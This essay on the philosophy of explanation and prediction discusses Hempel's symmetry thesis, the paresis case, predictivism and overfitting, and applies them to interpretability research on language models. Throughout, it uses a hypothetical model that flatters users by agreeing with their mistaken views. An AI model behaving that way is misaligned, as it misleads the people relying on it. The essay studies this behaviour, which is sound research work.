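# When Understanding Without Prediction Counts as Scientific Progress

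## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers of science usually name two aims for science: to explain what happens and to predict it. In much of physics, the same laws serve both aims. Those that explain a planet's orbit also give its position next year. Other sciences can explain much that they can't predict. Evolutionary biologists explain how existing species arose but seldom forecast new ones. Cleland (2011) points out in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that geologists predict earthquakes badly, even along well-mapped fault systems such as the San Andreas in California. Philosophers have long asked whether such sciences make progress in the full sense, and what people can safely do on the basis of their explanations. The same question has recently arisen about interpretability, the research that explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside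 it.

Suppose a research team finds that a language model, an AI system that produces text, agrees with its users' mistaken opinions too often. The team traces this behaviour to a small group of components. Some respond when a user has stated a view, and others use that signal to make agreement more likely. Colleagues find the account convincing, but the team cannot predict whether the model will behave the same way in a medical advice service that opens next week. Has the team made progress? And may the model's developer act on the account, for instance by retraining the model or by releasing it?

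### Explanation and understanding

An explanation is an account of why something happened or how it works, usually by its causes or its mechanism, meaning the parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of police explaining a car crash by reporting that the driver was speeding and there was ice on the road. It contrasts explanation with mere description. A bird guidebook, for instance, may describe a species accurately without explaining its development and behaviour. A catalogue of which parts of an AI model become active on which words is likewise a description. It becomes an explanation only when researchers show how that activity produces the model's answers.

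Understanding is a grasp of what a thing depends on, which a person can use to reason about it. Strevens argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) that having a correct explanation is not enough; a student can recite one from memory and be unable to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Understanding also comes in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* grades it by how well people can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well they can justify their commitment to it.

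The sense of understanding, the feeling of having understood something, is different from understanding and a poor guide to it. People commonly believe they know how pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets its lift, and are often badly wrong. Hindsight adds to the problem. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), the philosopher Douglas draws on work by J. D. Trout to describe how people settle on a story of how something came about, although they would never have constructed it beforehand, and then grow overconfident in it. So colleagues' finding the flattery account convincing is weak evidence for it by itself.

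### Prediction, including prediction of the past

A prediction is a claim about something the person making it does not yet know. Someone who says that the missing keys will turn out to be in yesterday's coat is predicting, even though the keys have been there since last night. Douglas defines prediction by what the predictor knows rather than by when the event happens, and she counts a claim as a prediction even if somebody else already knows the answer.

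A retrodiction is an inference from present evidence to a past event. For example, a fire investigator finds melted insulation in a burnt house and concludes that faulty wiring started the fire. If the investigator then says that the unopened fuse box will show the same damage, that is a prediction, even though the damage dates from the night of the fire. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians make such predictions deliberately. Britain's National Archives hold back many government documents for twenty years, so a historian can publish a prediction of what a closed file will show, with a level of confidence, and check it when the file opens. The paper also proposes prediction tournaments in which the organisers have read newly released papers and the contestants have not.

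Usage varies, which can mislead readers. Gill and colleagues call all such statements retrodictions. Cleland reserves both "prediction" and "retrodiction" for claims that follow logically from a hypothesis (or, for retrodiction, from a trace) together with background knowledge, so a geologist's educated guess about the fossils in an unvisited cliff is neither. Douglas's broader sense suits AI models better, because much of what researchers do not know about a model is already fixed, such as what its training data contained or how it behaved in conversations that nobody has read. A behavioural forecast is a narrower kind of prediction, about what a model will do on inputs or in situations that nobody has yet observed.

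Accommodation means fitting a theory to facts that were already known when it was built. A football commentator who explains on Monday why Saturday's match had to end in defeat has accommodated the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts Patrick Maher's thought experiment comparing accommodation with prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, yet almost anyone would trust the second person's call on the last toss more.

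The line between the two is less sharp in practice than the coin case suggests. According to the survey *State of the field*, philosophers since the late 1980s have mostly drawn it by asking whether the theorist considered a fact while building the theory, so a fact already on record can still count as predicted. The flattery team could easily make use of this by working out its account on half of its recorded conversations and testing it on the half it had left unread.

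Predictions also differ in what they are about. Doctors who know that most patients with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin can predict a recovery rate, but they can't deduce a single event, such as the recovery of a particular patient, John Jones. Mechanics can predict the effects of interventions. They can say with near certainty that an engine will stop if someone cuts the fuel line, even if they have no idea on what day it will next break down. Likewise, the flattery team might correctly predict that flattery will fall when they disable the components they found, even if they can't predict what the model will tell a given user or how often it will flatter users of the medical service. Saying that an account "does not predict" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies which kind of prediction it fails to make.

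Explaining and predicting can combine in four ways.

| | Predicts | Does not predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains** | Newton's mechanics, which accounts for a planet's path and gives its future position | The police account of a crash that nobody could have foretold |
| **Does not explain** | A neural network that forecasts the results of experiments, though nobody knows how it reaches them | Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots |

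*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses the network in the lower left. It grants that such a tool may be useful but holds that prediction is necessary, though not sufficient, for deep scientific understanding. If so, nothing in the upper right can amount to deep understanding. Douglas sets a weaker requirement, that an explanation must help people reach new predictions they can test, even if it could not have predicted the event it explains. On her view, Kipling's story is unscientific because nothing testable, or nothing that survives a test, follows from it.

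The police account passes her test easily. Nobody could have predicted who would crash or when, but the explanation, speed and ice, implies that crashes are more common on freezing nights and that gritting the road would prevent some of them. The account belongs in the upper right only if "predicts" means predicting single events. An account that yielded no predictions at all would be hard to distinguish from the leopard example.

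### Inside a neural network

Language models are neural networks, which are mathematical structures made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes on the resulting number. The weights are among the network's parameters, the values set by training. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters a little at a time until the outputs improve. The numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input are called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training.

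Researchers can read all of these numbers, which neuroscientists cannot do for a brain, but this access helps less than one would hope. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that the mathematics of a trained network is known exactly, but not why it produces the observed behaviour. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, attribute this difficulty to the number and complexity of the interactions between neurons, which keep scientists from matching the activity to anything they recognise in the data.

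Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for better units of analysis, called features. A feature is usually taken to be something the network represents by a pattern in its activations, such as the presence of a cat in the text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the term. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Such combinations would let a network represent far more features than it has neurons, if only a few features are active at once.

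A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to recover such combinations. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, training pushes most of that list to zero on any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few entries that remain. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one feature. The rebuilding loses some information. When researchers replaced the real activations in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. It is also not settled that these entries are the right units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

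A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. In one well-known circuit, a group of attention heads lets a model identify the indirect object of a clause, the person to whom something is given.

Three further tools test what a component or a pattern does:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations.
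- Ablation disables part of a system to see what changes.
- Steering changes the activations while the model runs, often by adding the pattern for some feature, in order to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

These tools support claims of different strength, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carefully describe the gaps in what each can show in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, because models carry linguistic information that their task does not require. Ablation and steering can show that a component affects the behaviour, but not what job the component does. Ablation is even harder to interpret because later parts of a network can partly make up for a removed part. It also matters for the flattery team that ablation and steering show how a model responds to interventions,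 which does not establish how the undisturbed model will behave in a new setting.

Problems usually start with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data on which a model was trained. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. For such a model, a photograph of a fish in open water could be out-of-distribution, and its past accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it would do. Explanations have the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat-format text had one. An account of a model's internals can therefore be sound for the inputs researchers used to develop it but fail to cover others.

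*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes interpretability as still largely a qualitative science that relies more on human judgement than on compact laws. Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless set a practical standard for the field. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Under this definition, a team that can switch off a model's flattery but can't predict it can still claim some understanding.

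### What hangs on the answer

The decisions at stake belong to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what they ought to do, and some require more from an explanation than others. A laboratory choosing what to research needs only a reason to think that one line of work is more promising than another, and a wrong choice wastes time and money. A developer choosing how to train a model needs to know what an intervention will do, such as whether new training data will remove the flattery or merely teach the model a subtler form of it. Deciding whether to release a model is hardest, because the developer needs some idea of how often the model will misbehave among users and tasks that no test has covered. Where one failure could be catastrophic, even a well-measured average rate of misbehavior may not be enough.

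The flattery team's case therefore raises three questions. The first is what scientific progress consists in. Philosophers disagree over whether science advances by gathering truths, solving problems or deepening understanding, and on some of these views the team has made progress simply because its account is correct. The second is how anyone can tell that progress has been made, since a false account may feel just as illuminating as a true one. The third is when an explanation is enough to act on. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A team might be right but unable to show it, or it might show that it is right and still lack grounds for a release. A rough and doubtful account, meanwhile, could justify spending a month on another experiment.

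## Must a good explanation have been able to predict?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published a theory of explanation that sets a demanding standard for accounts such as the flattery team's. They held, in a passage Douglas quotes, that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had known its premises early enough could have used them to predict the event. This view became known as the symmetry thesis, because it claims that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what people know at the time. Most philosophers had given it up by the late 1960s, but they objected to different parts of it, and one part is harder to refute than the thesis's reputation suggests.

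### Explanation as an argument from laws

The theory treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event. Hempel, who defended and extended the theory in his long 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates it there with something John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. When Dewey took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles grew out from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, which expanded and pushed the soap film outwards. Later the glass and the air cooled, and the air contracted. A full explanation would list the particular conditions, such as the temperature of the suds, and the laws that govern gases, heat and elastic films. The behaviour of the bubbles would follow from these by logic alone.

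```
C1, C2, ..., Ck     (particular conditions)
L1, L2, ..., Lr     (general laws)
-------------------
E                   (the event)
```

Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning "concerning laws". The premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs, and they must be true for the explanation to be true. A law supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as that a gas would have expanded if it had been heated. A generalisation that merely happens to hold doesn't support such claims. Every member of a certain school board may be bald, but it doesn't follow that another man would be bald if he belonged to it, so membership can't explain anyone's baldness.

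This model makes explanation and prediction symmetrical because, if the conditions and laws entail the event, anyone who had known them beforehand could have deduced that it would happen. Hempel cautions that even in astronomy, a forecast of where Mars will be next year needs a further premise about the coming year, for instance that no unexpected comet will hit the planet.

Many scientific laws state only probabilities, and Hempel developed a second model in the 1960s to cover them. His main example is John Jones, who recovered from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. F stands for having such an infection and receiving penicillin, G for recovering, and i for Jones's case.

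```
p(G, F) = r         (the probability of G, given F, is r)
Fi                  (case i is an F)
=================== [r]
Gi                  (case i is a G)
```

The double line means that the premises support the conclusion to degree r without entailing it. Hempel requires r to be "fairly close to 1", though he declines to name a minimum. Such an explanation still gives good grounds for expecting the event, so it could have served as a prediction, though a fallible one.

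Further true information can reverse the conclusion of a statistical argument, which cannot happen with a deductive one. Hempel imagines asking why the weather at Stanford is warm and sunny on 27 November. Suppose that 95% of November days there are warm and sunny, but that only 20% of days following a cold, rainy day are, and that the 26th was cold and rainy. Both figures are correct, but the first makes sunshine on the 27th very likely and the second makes it unlikely. Someone free to choose between them could "explain" whatever weather occurred. Hempel therefore requires an explanation to use the probability for the narrowest class in which current knowledge places the case, here the days that follow cold, rainy ones. Whether a statistical explanation is acceptable thus depends on what people know at the time. Doctors who learn that Jones's strain resists penicillin, for example, can no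 longer explain his recovery by the drug's general success rate.

### Predictions that do not explain

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of this debate, follows Hempel in splitting the symmetry thesis into two claims:

- (i) Every explanation could have served as a prediction.
- (ii) Every prediction is an explanation.

Hempel defended (i) and left (ii) open. Two of the cases Salmon collects count against (ii). Suppose a storm always follows a sharp fall in the reading of a working barometer. The reading and this regularity together entail that a storm is coming, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, since atmospheric conditions cause both. In the second case, sailors before Newton knew how the tides vary with the moon's position and phase. They could work out the time of high water from a table without knowing why the water rose. Newton explained the tides by supplying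 the causal connection.

Hempel discusses the similar case of Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. They allow doctors to predict the fever but do not explain it. Hempel defends his view by suggesting that the rule "spots, then measles" may not be a law, because a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. The same could be said of the barometer, since someone could seal it in a box and pump out the air without bringing on a storm.

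This defence protects (ii) only by excluding most of the predictions that people make. Salmon mentions someone who has found many figs from one tree tasteless and warns a friend not to eat the next. The warning is sensible, but it does not rest on a law of nature. The defence also does not help where the laws are genuine. An astronomer can deduce last month's lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon today, using the same laws of motion that would have predicted it. A surveyor can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun. Yet today's positions did not cause last month's eclipse, and the shadow does not make the pole as tall as it is. These arguments have the right logical form, but they reason in the opposite direction to the dependence.

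The same issue arises with machine prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly in systems outside its training data (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that was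 given the true masses, velocities and positions.

This result concerns how the network extended what it had learned to a new task, so it is indirect evidence about how the network predicted orbits. It also depends on the set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) notes that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and simpler orbits, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network was given. When it was given only two, probes could read the gravitational force from its activations almost exactly (R² about 0.999). When it was given a hundred, R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but probes could read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost exactly.

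The second network thus resembled Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and the first resembled Newton, who explained them by a force. Probes show what information is present in a network, not what the network uses. The Keplerian network, which had the long view, made the more accurate predictions, so someone who judged by accuracy alone would have picked it. Neither experiment refutes (ii), because (ii) is about arguments and a network's output is not an argument from laws. But both count against the looser idea that anything that predicts very well must contain the explanation somewhere.

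### Paresis, an explanation of an unlikely event

The best-known objection to (i) is Michael Scriven's, published in 1959. Paresis is a late form of syphilis. It develops only in people whose syphilis has passed through its earlier stages, including a latent one, without treatment, and only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis get it. In the usual version of the example, which Kitcher gives in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, the patient is a mayor. His untreated syphilis seems a good explanation of why he got paresis, but a doctor who had known about the infection should still have predicted that he would not get it.

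An invented town of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have latent untreated syphilis, makes the numbers easier to see.

| | Develop paresis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent untreated syphilis | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

A doctor who forecasts "no paresis" for each of the 1,000 infected people will be right 750 times, compared with 250 times for a doctor who forecasts "paresis" for each. So "no paresis" is the better forecast for the mayor, even though the mayor does develop paresis.

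The infection still explains his illness, because the illness depended on it. The infection raised his chance of paresis from zero to 25%. If doctors had treated him with penicillin in time, he would not have developed paresis, and if they had treated everyone, the town would have had no cases. We can therefore explain what made the illness possible and what would have prevented it, even if the illness was unlikely.

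Another of Salmon's examples shows that a high probability is not enough either. A man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the outcome was certain, but the pills don't explain it, because his chance of pregnancy would have been zero without them. To explain an outcome, a factor must make a causal difference to it. A falling barometer goes with a higher chance of storms but doesn't cause them. In the paresis case, the relevant comparison is between the mayor as he was and the same man without the infection.

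A patient with untreated syphilis has a 75% chance of escaping paresis. Oddly, then, the syphilis comes closer to meeting Hempel's demand for a high probability as an explanation of why a patient escaped paresis than of why the mayor developed it. Kitcher reports that Richard Jeffrey and Salmon both raised the general objection around 1970, arguing that the requirement rules out apparently good explanations of improbable events.

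Kitcher describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's proposal that a why-question always involves a contrast, so that "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?". On this view, syphilis explains why the mayor fell ill rather than his deputy, who never had it, but not why he fell ill rather than another patient with untreated syphilis. Many disputes about whether something "really" explains an event may arise because people have different contrasts in mind.

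The doctor can still predict roughly how many people in the town will develop paresis. If the 1,000 cases are independent of one another, there is about a 95% chance that the number will be between 223 and 277. Hempel accepts similar reasoning as an explanation of why 10,000 tosses of a fair coin gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since the chance of such a result is above 95%. Yet from the same facts, the doctor would have wrongly predicted that the mayor would not develop paresis. The flattery team could face a similar problem. If its model flattered in a quarter of the conversations where the components the team found were active, and never otherwise, the team could explain each instance of flattery by those components, but its best forecast for any single conversation would still be "no flattery".

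### Hempel's reply

Hempel denies that syphilis by itself explains the mayor's paresis, because so few people with syphilis develop it. He argues that a necessary condition is not in general an explanation. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's winning first prize by saying that he had bought a ticket.

The sweepstakes example shows only that a necessary condition fails to answer one question. People who ask why a man won a lottery normally want to know why he won rather than the other ticket-holders, and his having bought a ticket doesn't explain that. It would explain why he won and his brother, who never buys a ticket, did not. In the same way, syphilis fails as an explanation when the comparison is with other infected patients.

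Hempel's second argument concerns explanations with a premise that is known only from the event they explain. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some skin cancers, although most people exposed to it stay healthy. Hempel proposes that a full explanation of a particular cancer must add that the patient was sensitive to radiation. Exposure, sensitivity and the law that sensitive people develop cancer when exposed together entail the cancer, so anyone who had known all three could have predicted it. But doctors learn of the sensitivity only from the cancer. Hempel calls such explanations self-evidencing and argues that they are not circular, because the event is evidence for a premise but is not itself a premise. He treats a murder from jealousy the same way, since we learn only from the killing that the jealousy was strong enough to lead to it.

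On this reply, (i) is the conditional claim that an explanation could have predicted the event *if* someone had known its premises in time. This can be true even where nobody could have known them. For paresis, the missing premise would be some susceptibility that the mayor shared with the other 249 patients. A medical researcher might well bet that there is one and look for it. But until somebody finds an independent test for it, saying that the mayor was susceptible adds little to saying that he fell ill.

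There may also be no hidden factor to find. Hempel himself uses the example of radon, which has a half-life of 3.82 days. The chance that a given atom will decay within a fixed period does not depend on its age or surroundings, and over about 1.6 days it is 25%, the same as the mayor's chance of paresis. If one atom decays in that time and its neighbour doesn't, there is no hidden sensitivity in physics that distinguishes them. Kitcher reports that some critics object that the high-probability requirement makes sense only if all explanation is ultimately deductive. The skin cancer argument seems to support them, since it defends a statistical explanation by turning it into a deduction.

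Salmon distinguishes a narrow symmetry thesis, which covers only deductive explanations, from a broad one, which also covers statistical explanations. The paresis case can't refute claim (i) of the narrow thesis, which amounts to saying that the conclusion of a deductive explanation follows from its premises. That is true by definition, and if syphilis does not entail paresis, the syphilis account was never a deductive explanation. Salmon does find the case "quite telling" against claim (i) of the broad thesis. Because Salmon takes evolutionary theory to be statistical, he thinks Scriven's other example, evolutionary biology, also bears at most on the broad thesis.

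The surviving part of the thesis is therefore safe but has little content. Hempel's more substantial claim was that any acceptable explanation of an event must give good grounds for expecting it. Paresis is strong evidence against that claim. Like the explanation of paresis, most explanations in medicine, biology and the study of AI models identify something that made an outcome possible or more likely without making it probable.

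### Douglas's weaker demand

Explanation is still connected to prediction, though Douglas thinks that philosophers more or less denied this after the symmetry thesis fell. A paragraph in the 1948 paper said that explanations are important because of their "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate new events and to some extent control them. Hempel left that paragraph out when he reprinted the paper in 1965. Douglas's weaker requirement, that an explanation must lead to new testable predictions, recovers this idea without the logic that came with it. She considers an explanation that leads to none scientifically suspect.

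Her reason is that human abilities are limited. A being that could already foresee everything might have no use for explanations. People need them to organize a complicated world so they can think about it, and they can then ask what else should be true if an explanation is right. The step from explanation to prediction may be a deduction, an analogy, or a guess about how a familiar mechanism would behave in slightly different conditions. The predictions then provide a check on the explanation that the sense of understanding can't.

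One of Hempel's own examples fits this account well. In the seventeenth century Evangelista Torricelli sought to explain why suction pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet. He proposed that the weight of the surrounding air pushes the water up and can balance no more than 34 feet of it. The behaviour of pumps was already familiar, so nobody needed to predict it. But the explanation also implied that mercury, about 14 times as heavy as water, would rise to somewhat less than two and a half feet, and it did. It further implied that the column of mercury would be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in France, and found that the column was shorter there.

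The syphilis explanation passes the same test, although it failed Hempel's. It implies that the next patient with paresis will have had untreated syphilis, and that a town that treats every infection early will have no paresis. Either prediction could fail, and a single well-documented case of paresis in someone who had never had syphilis would refute the claim that only people with untreated syphilis get it.

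Just-so stories do badly by this standard. Kipling's tale of the leopard does not settle whether other animals should be acquiring spots in the same way. Douglas allows scientists to keep an explanation after its first failed prediction, since the failure may have a repairable cause. Uranus strayed from its predicted path because the list of conditions omitted Neptune, so astronomers could keep Newton's laws. Mercury's deviation, however, required new laws. But Douglas calls it unscientific to cling to an explanation after its predictions have plainly and widely failed, however much the explanation would account for if it were true.

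An event that happened only once can have a scientific explanation, provided that it left effects nobody has yet examined, which the explanation can predict. Douglas compares two explanations of such events. One attributes an event to a fairy who will never return, and nothing further follows from it. The other is the big bang, which has consequences that astronomers can still look for, such as faint background radiation with a particular texture across the sky.

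A false explanation can predict well, which raises the question of whether Douglas's demand is strict enough. The claim that falling barometers cause storms would produce a long series of successful forecasts, and would fail only when someone forced the needle down by hand and no storm arrived. An explanation should therefore be judged by whether scientists have tested predictions that differ from those of its rivals, not by how many of its predictions succeed. Douglas does say that scientists should look for such predictions. In the barometer case, they are predictions about what an intervention will do.

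The opposite worry is that the demand is too strict. A counterexample would be an explanation that scientists were right to accept even though no new test followed from it. Suppose engineers examine every fragment of a burst boiler and conclude that one bad weld gave way, and the owner then melts down the remains. Nothing about that boiler is left to predict, but the engineers' conclusion is surely not suspect. Douglas could answer that the conclusion still has implications for other boilers with similar welds, and in most real cases some general claim of this kind will be available. A convincing counterexample would need a cause that never operates elsewhere and has no unexamined effects. The explanation's only support would then be facts that scientists already knew when they proposed it. Whether such an explanation could deserve acceptance depends on how much weaker the support from known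 facts is than the support from a successful prediction.

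## What a successful prediction adds

The engineers who blamed the burst boiler on a weld had only known facts to go on, but those facts still support their conclusion. Some philosophers once denied that a theory gains support from facts it was built to fit, but hardly anyone does now. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) explains why. A scientist might take a hypothesis that has correctly predicted a series of results and modify it to fit one further, awkward result. If facts a hypothesis was designed to fit gave it no support, the improved version would have none, because the scientist designed it to fit every result, while the worse version it replaced would be well supported. Known facts therefore give some support, and the remaining question is what a successful prediction adds.

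### Four services

A successful prediction can do four things for a theory and the people who use it:

- It guards against fitting the story to known facts.
- It tells rival explanations apart.
- It tests the theory under new conditions.
- It guides action directly.

The periodic table shows how prediction guards against mere patches. When chemists discovered argon in the 1890s, Mendeleev's table had no place for it, so they added a column. The new column implied that there were more such elements, and chemists soon found neon and others. *State of the field* concludes from this case that an accommodation has to lead to further predictions to count as more than a patch.

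A dispute about the nature of light shows how a prediction can distinguish between rival theories. In 1819 a commission of the French Academy of Sciences considered Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave. The theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. If light consisted of particles, as many physicists then believed, the centre should have been dark. When the experiment was done, there was a bright spot at the centre of the shadow.

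A theory may fit every case so far only because those cases share a feature nobody has noticed, so it matters whether the theory also holds under new conditions. Carrying a barometer up a mountain tested Torricelli's explanation where nobody had tried it. If the flattery team had studied only conversations in English, a correct prediction about conversations in Japanese would show that its account doesn't depend on the language.

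Douglas notes that people can base decisions on predictions that have proved reliable. They don't need to know why the predictions come true. For example, sailors could plan their departures using tide tables that didn't explain the tides.

A successful prediction supports a theory less when there is no explanation behind it. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the sun, gave roughly the right distances for Uranus and the asteroid belt before astronomers had found either. But astronomers later found Neptune far from where the formula put it. *State of the field* argues that they could easily dismiss the earlier successes as flukes, because nobody had proposed a mechanism that those successes could support.

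### Does it matter which came first?

The nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell held that a true theory must predict phenomena as well as account for them. John Stuart Mill answered that successful predictions impress only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The disagreement persists. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, reports that when he asked audiences to vote, most favoured prediction, but a large minority thought it made no difference whether the theory or the evidence came first.

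The minority argue that evidence supports a theory because of what the theory says and what the evidence is, and neither depends on when somebody thought of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colin Howson's example of an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, gets black 620 times, and concludes that about 62% of the tickets are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, although it was built from them. Keynes also explained why prediction seems to add more support than it does. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason provides the extra support.

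Defenders of prediction often reply that only a prediction puts a theory at risk. Lipton illustrates this view with his two sons. One shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bullseye, while the other shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. Lipton finds the comparison tempting but mistaken, because it confuses the theory with the theorist. A scientist who already knows the data runs no risk of embarrassment, but the theory would still have been wrong if the data had been different.

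Lipton's own argument is about how scientists behave. They want a theory that is simple and fits a wide range of evidence, but these aims conflict. Scientists who know about an awkward result may add a complication to cover it, perhaps without noticing, which Lipton calls fudging. Scientists who don't yet know the result have no motive to add the complication and wouldn't know which one to add. He compares this with a double-blind drug trial, in which doctors judge their patients more reliably because they don't know who received the drug.

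He also offers a simpler argument. Scientists can choose which predictions to test, and they will tend to choose precise and varied ones that would make the strongest case. As he admits, this shows only that predictions as a group are stronger than accommodations, not that a particular fact would have given more support if someone had predicted it.

If Lipton is right about fudging, a prediction is valuable as a sign that the theory is sound and that nobody has adjusted it to fit the data. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism. Marc Lange's variation on the coin-tossing case supports it. If the 99 tosses had strictly alternated between tails and heads, we would trust the person who had watched them about as much as the person who had predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern.

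Critics such as Robin Collins infer that prediction adds nothing once scientists can see how simple and unified a theory is. *State of the field* answers that scientists can seldom see this while they are still working the theory out. They disagree about what counts as simple, and can usually agree more easily on whether a prediction came true. This seems right for young sciences whose explanations are mostly in words, including interpretability.

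Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too, because accommodated data are more likely to be accurate. Scientists who have published a prediction have a motive to manipulate the data that would confirm it, but nobody could have faked data to suit a theory that did not yet exist. Dellsén also argues that this is compatible with prediction having other advantages. The flattery team could avoid tailoring its account to the data by settling on the account before anyone looks at the test conversations, and could guard against manipulated data by asking outsiders to collect those conversations.

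### A line and a polynomial

Fudging is easiest to see in curve-fitting, where it is called overfitting. A curve overfits when it follows chance variations in a data set along with the underlying pattern.

Suppose that a spring stretches by 10 mm for each weight hung on it, and that whoever measures it makes errors of up to 1 mm. The first ten readings might be these:

| Weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
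|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch (mm) | 11 | 19 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 60 | 71 | 80 | 89 | 100 |

A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its slope and its starting height. The line that best fits these readings starts at 0.27 mm and rises by 9.95 mm per weight. A ninth-degree polynomial, which uses powers of the number of weights up to the ninth, has ten adjustable parameters and can pass through all ten points. Adding an eleventh weight stretches the spring to 110 mm.

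| | Parameters | Largest error on the first ten | Prediction for the eleventh | Error on the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1.2 mm | 109.7 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 mm | 264 mm | 154 mm |

The polynomial does so badly because it computes the eleventh value by multiplying each of the ten readings by a fixed number, some as large as 252, and adding the results. The underlying 10 mm per weight still gives the correct 110 mm, but the small measurement errors grow into an error of 154 mm. Seeing the eleventh reading would not fix this. Votsis points out in *Objectivity in Confirmation* that one can always add a term to make a polynomial fit a stray point. A tenth-degree polynomial would fit all eleven readings perfectly and could be just as wrong about the twelfth.

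The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict without waiting for new data. His criterion rewards a model for fitting the data and charges it for each adjustable parameter:

```
score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) - k

k = number of adjustable parameters
```

If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the line scores −4.9 and the polynomial −10, leaving out a constant they share. The polynomial gains 2.9 points for its better fit and loses 8 for its extra parameters. The criterion also penalizes poor fit, so a horizontal line would score about −4,089 despite having only one parameter.

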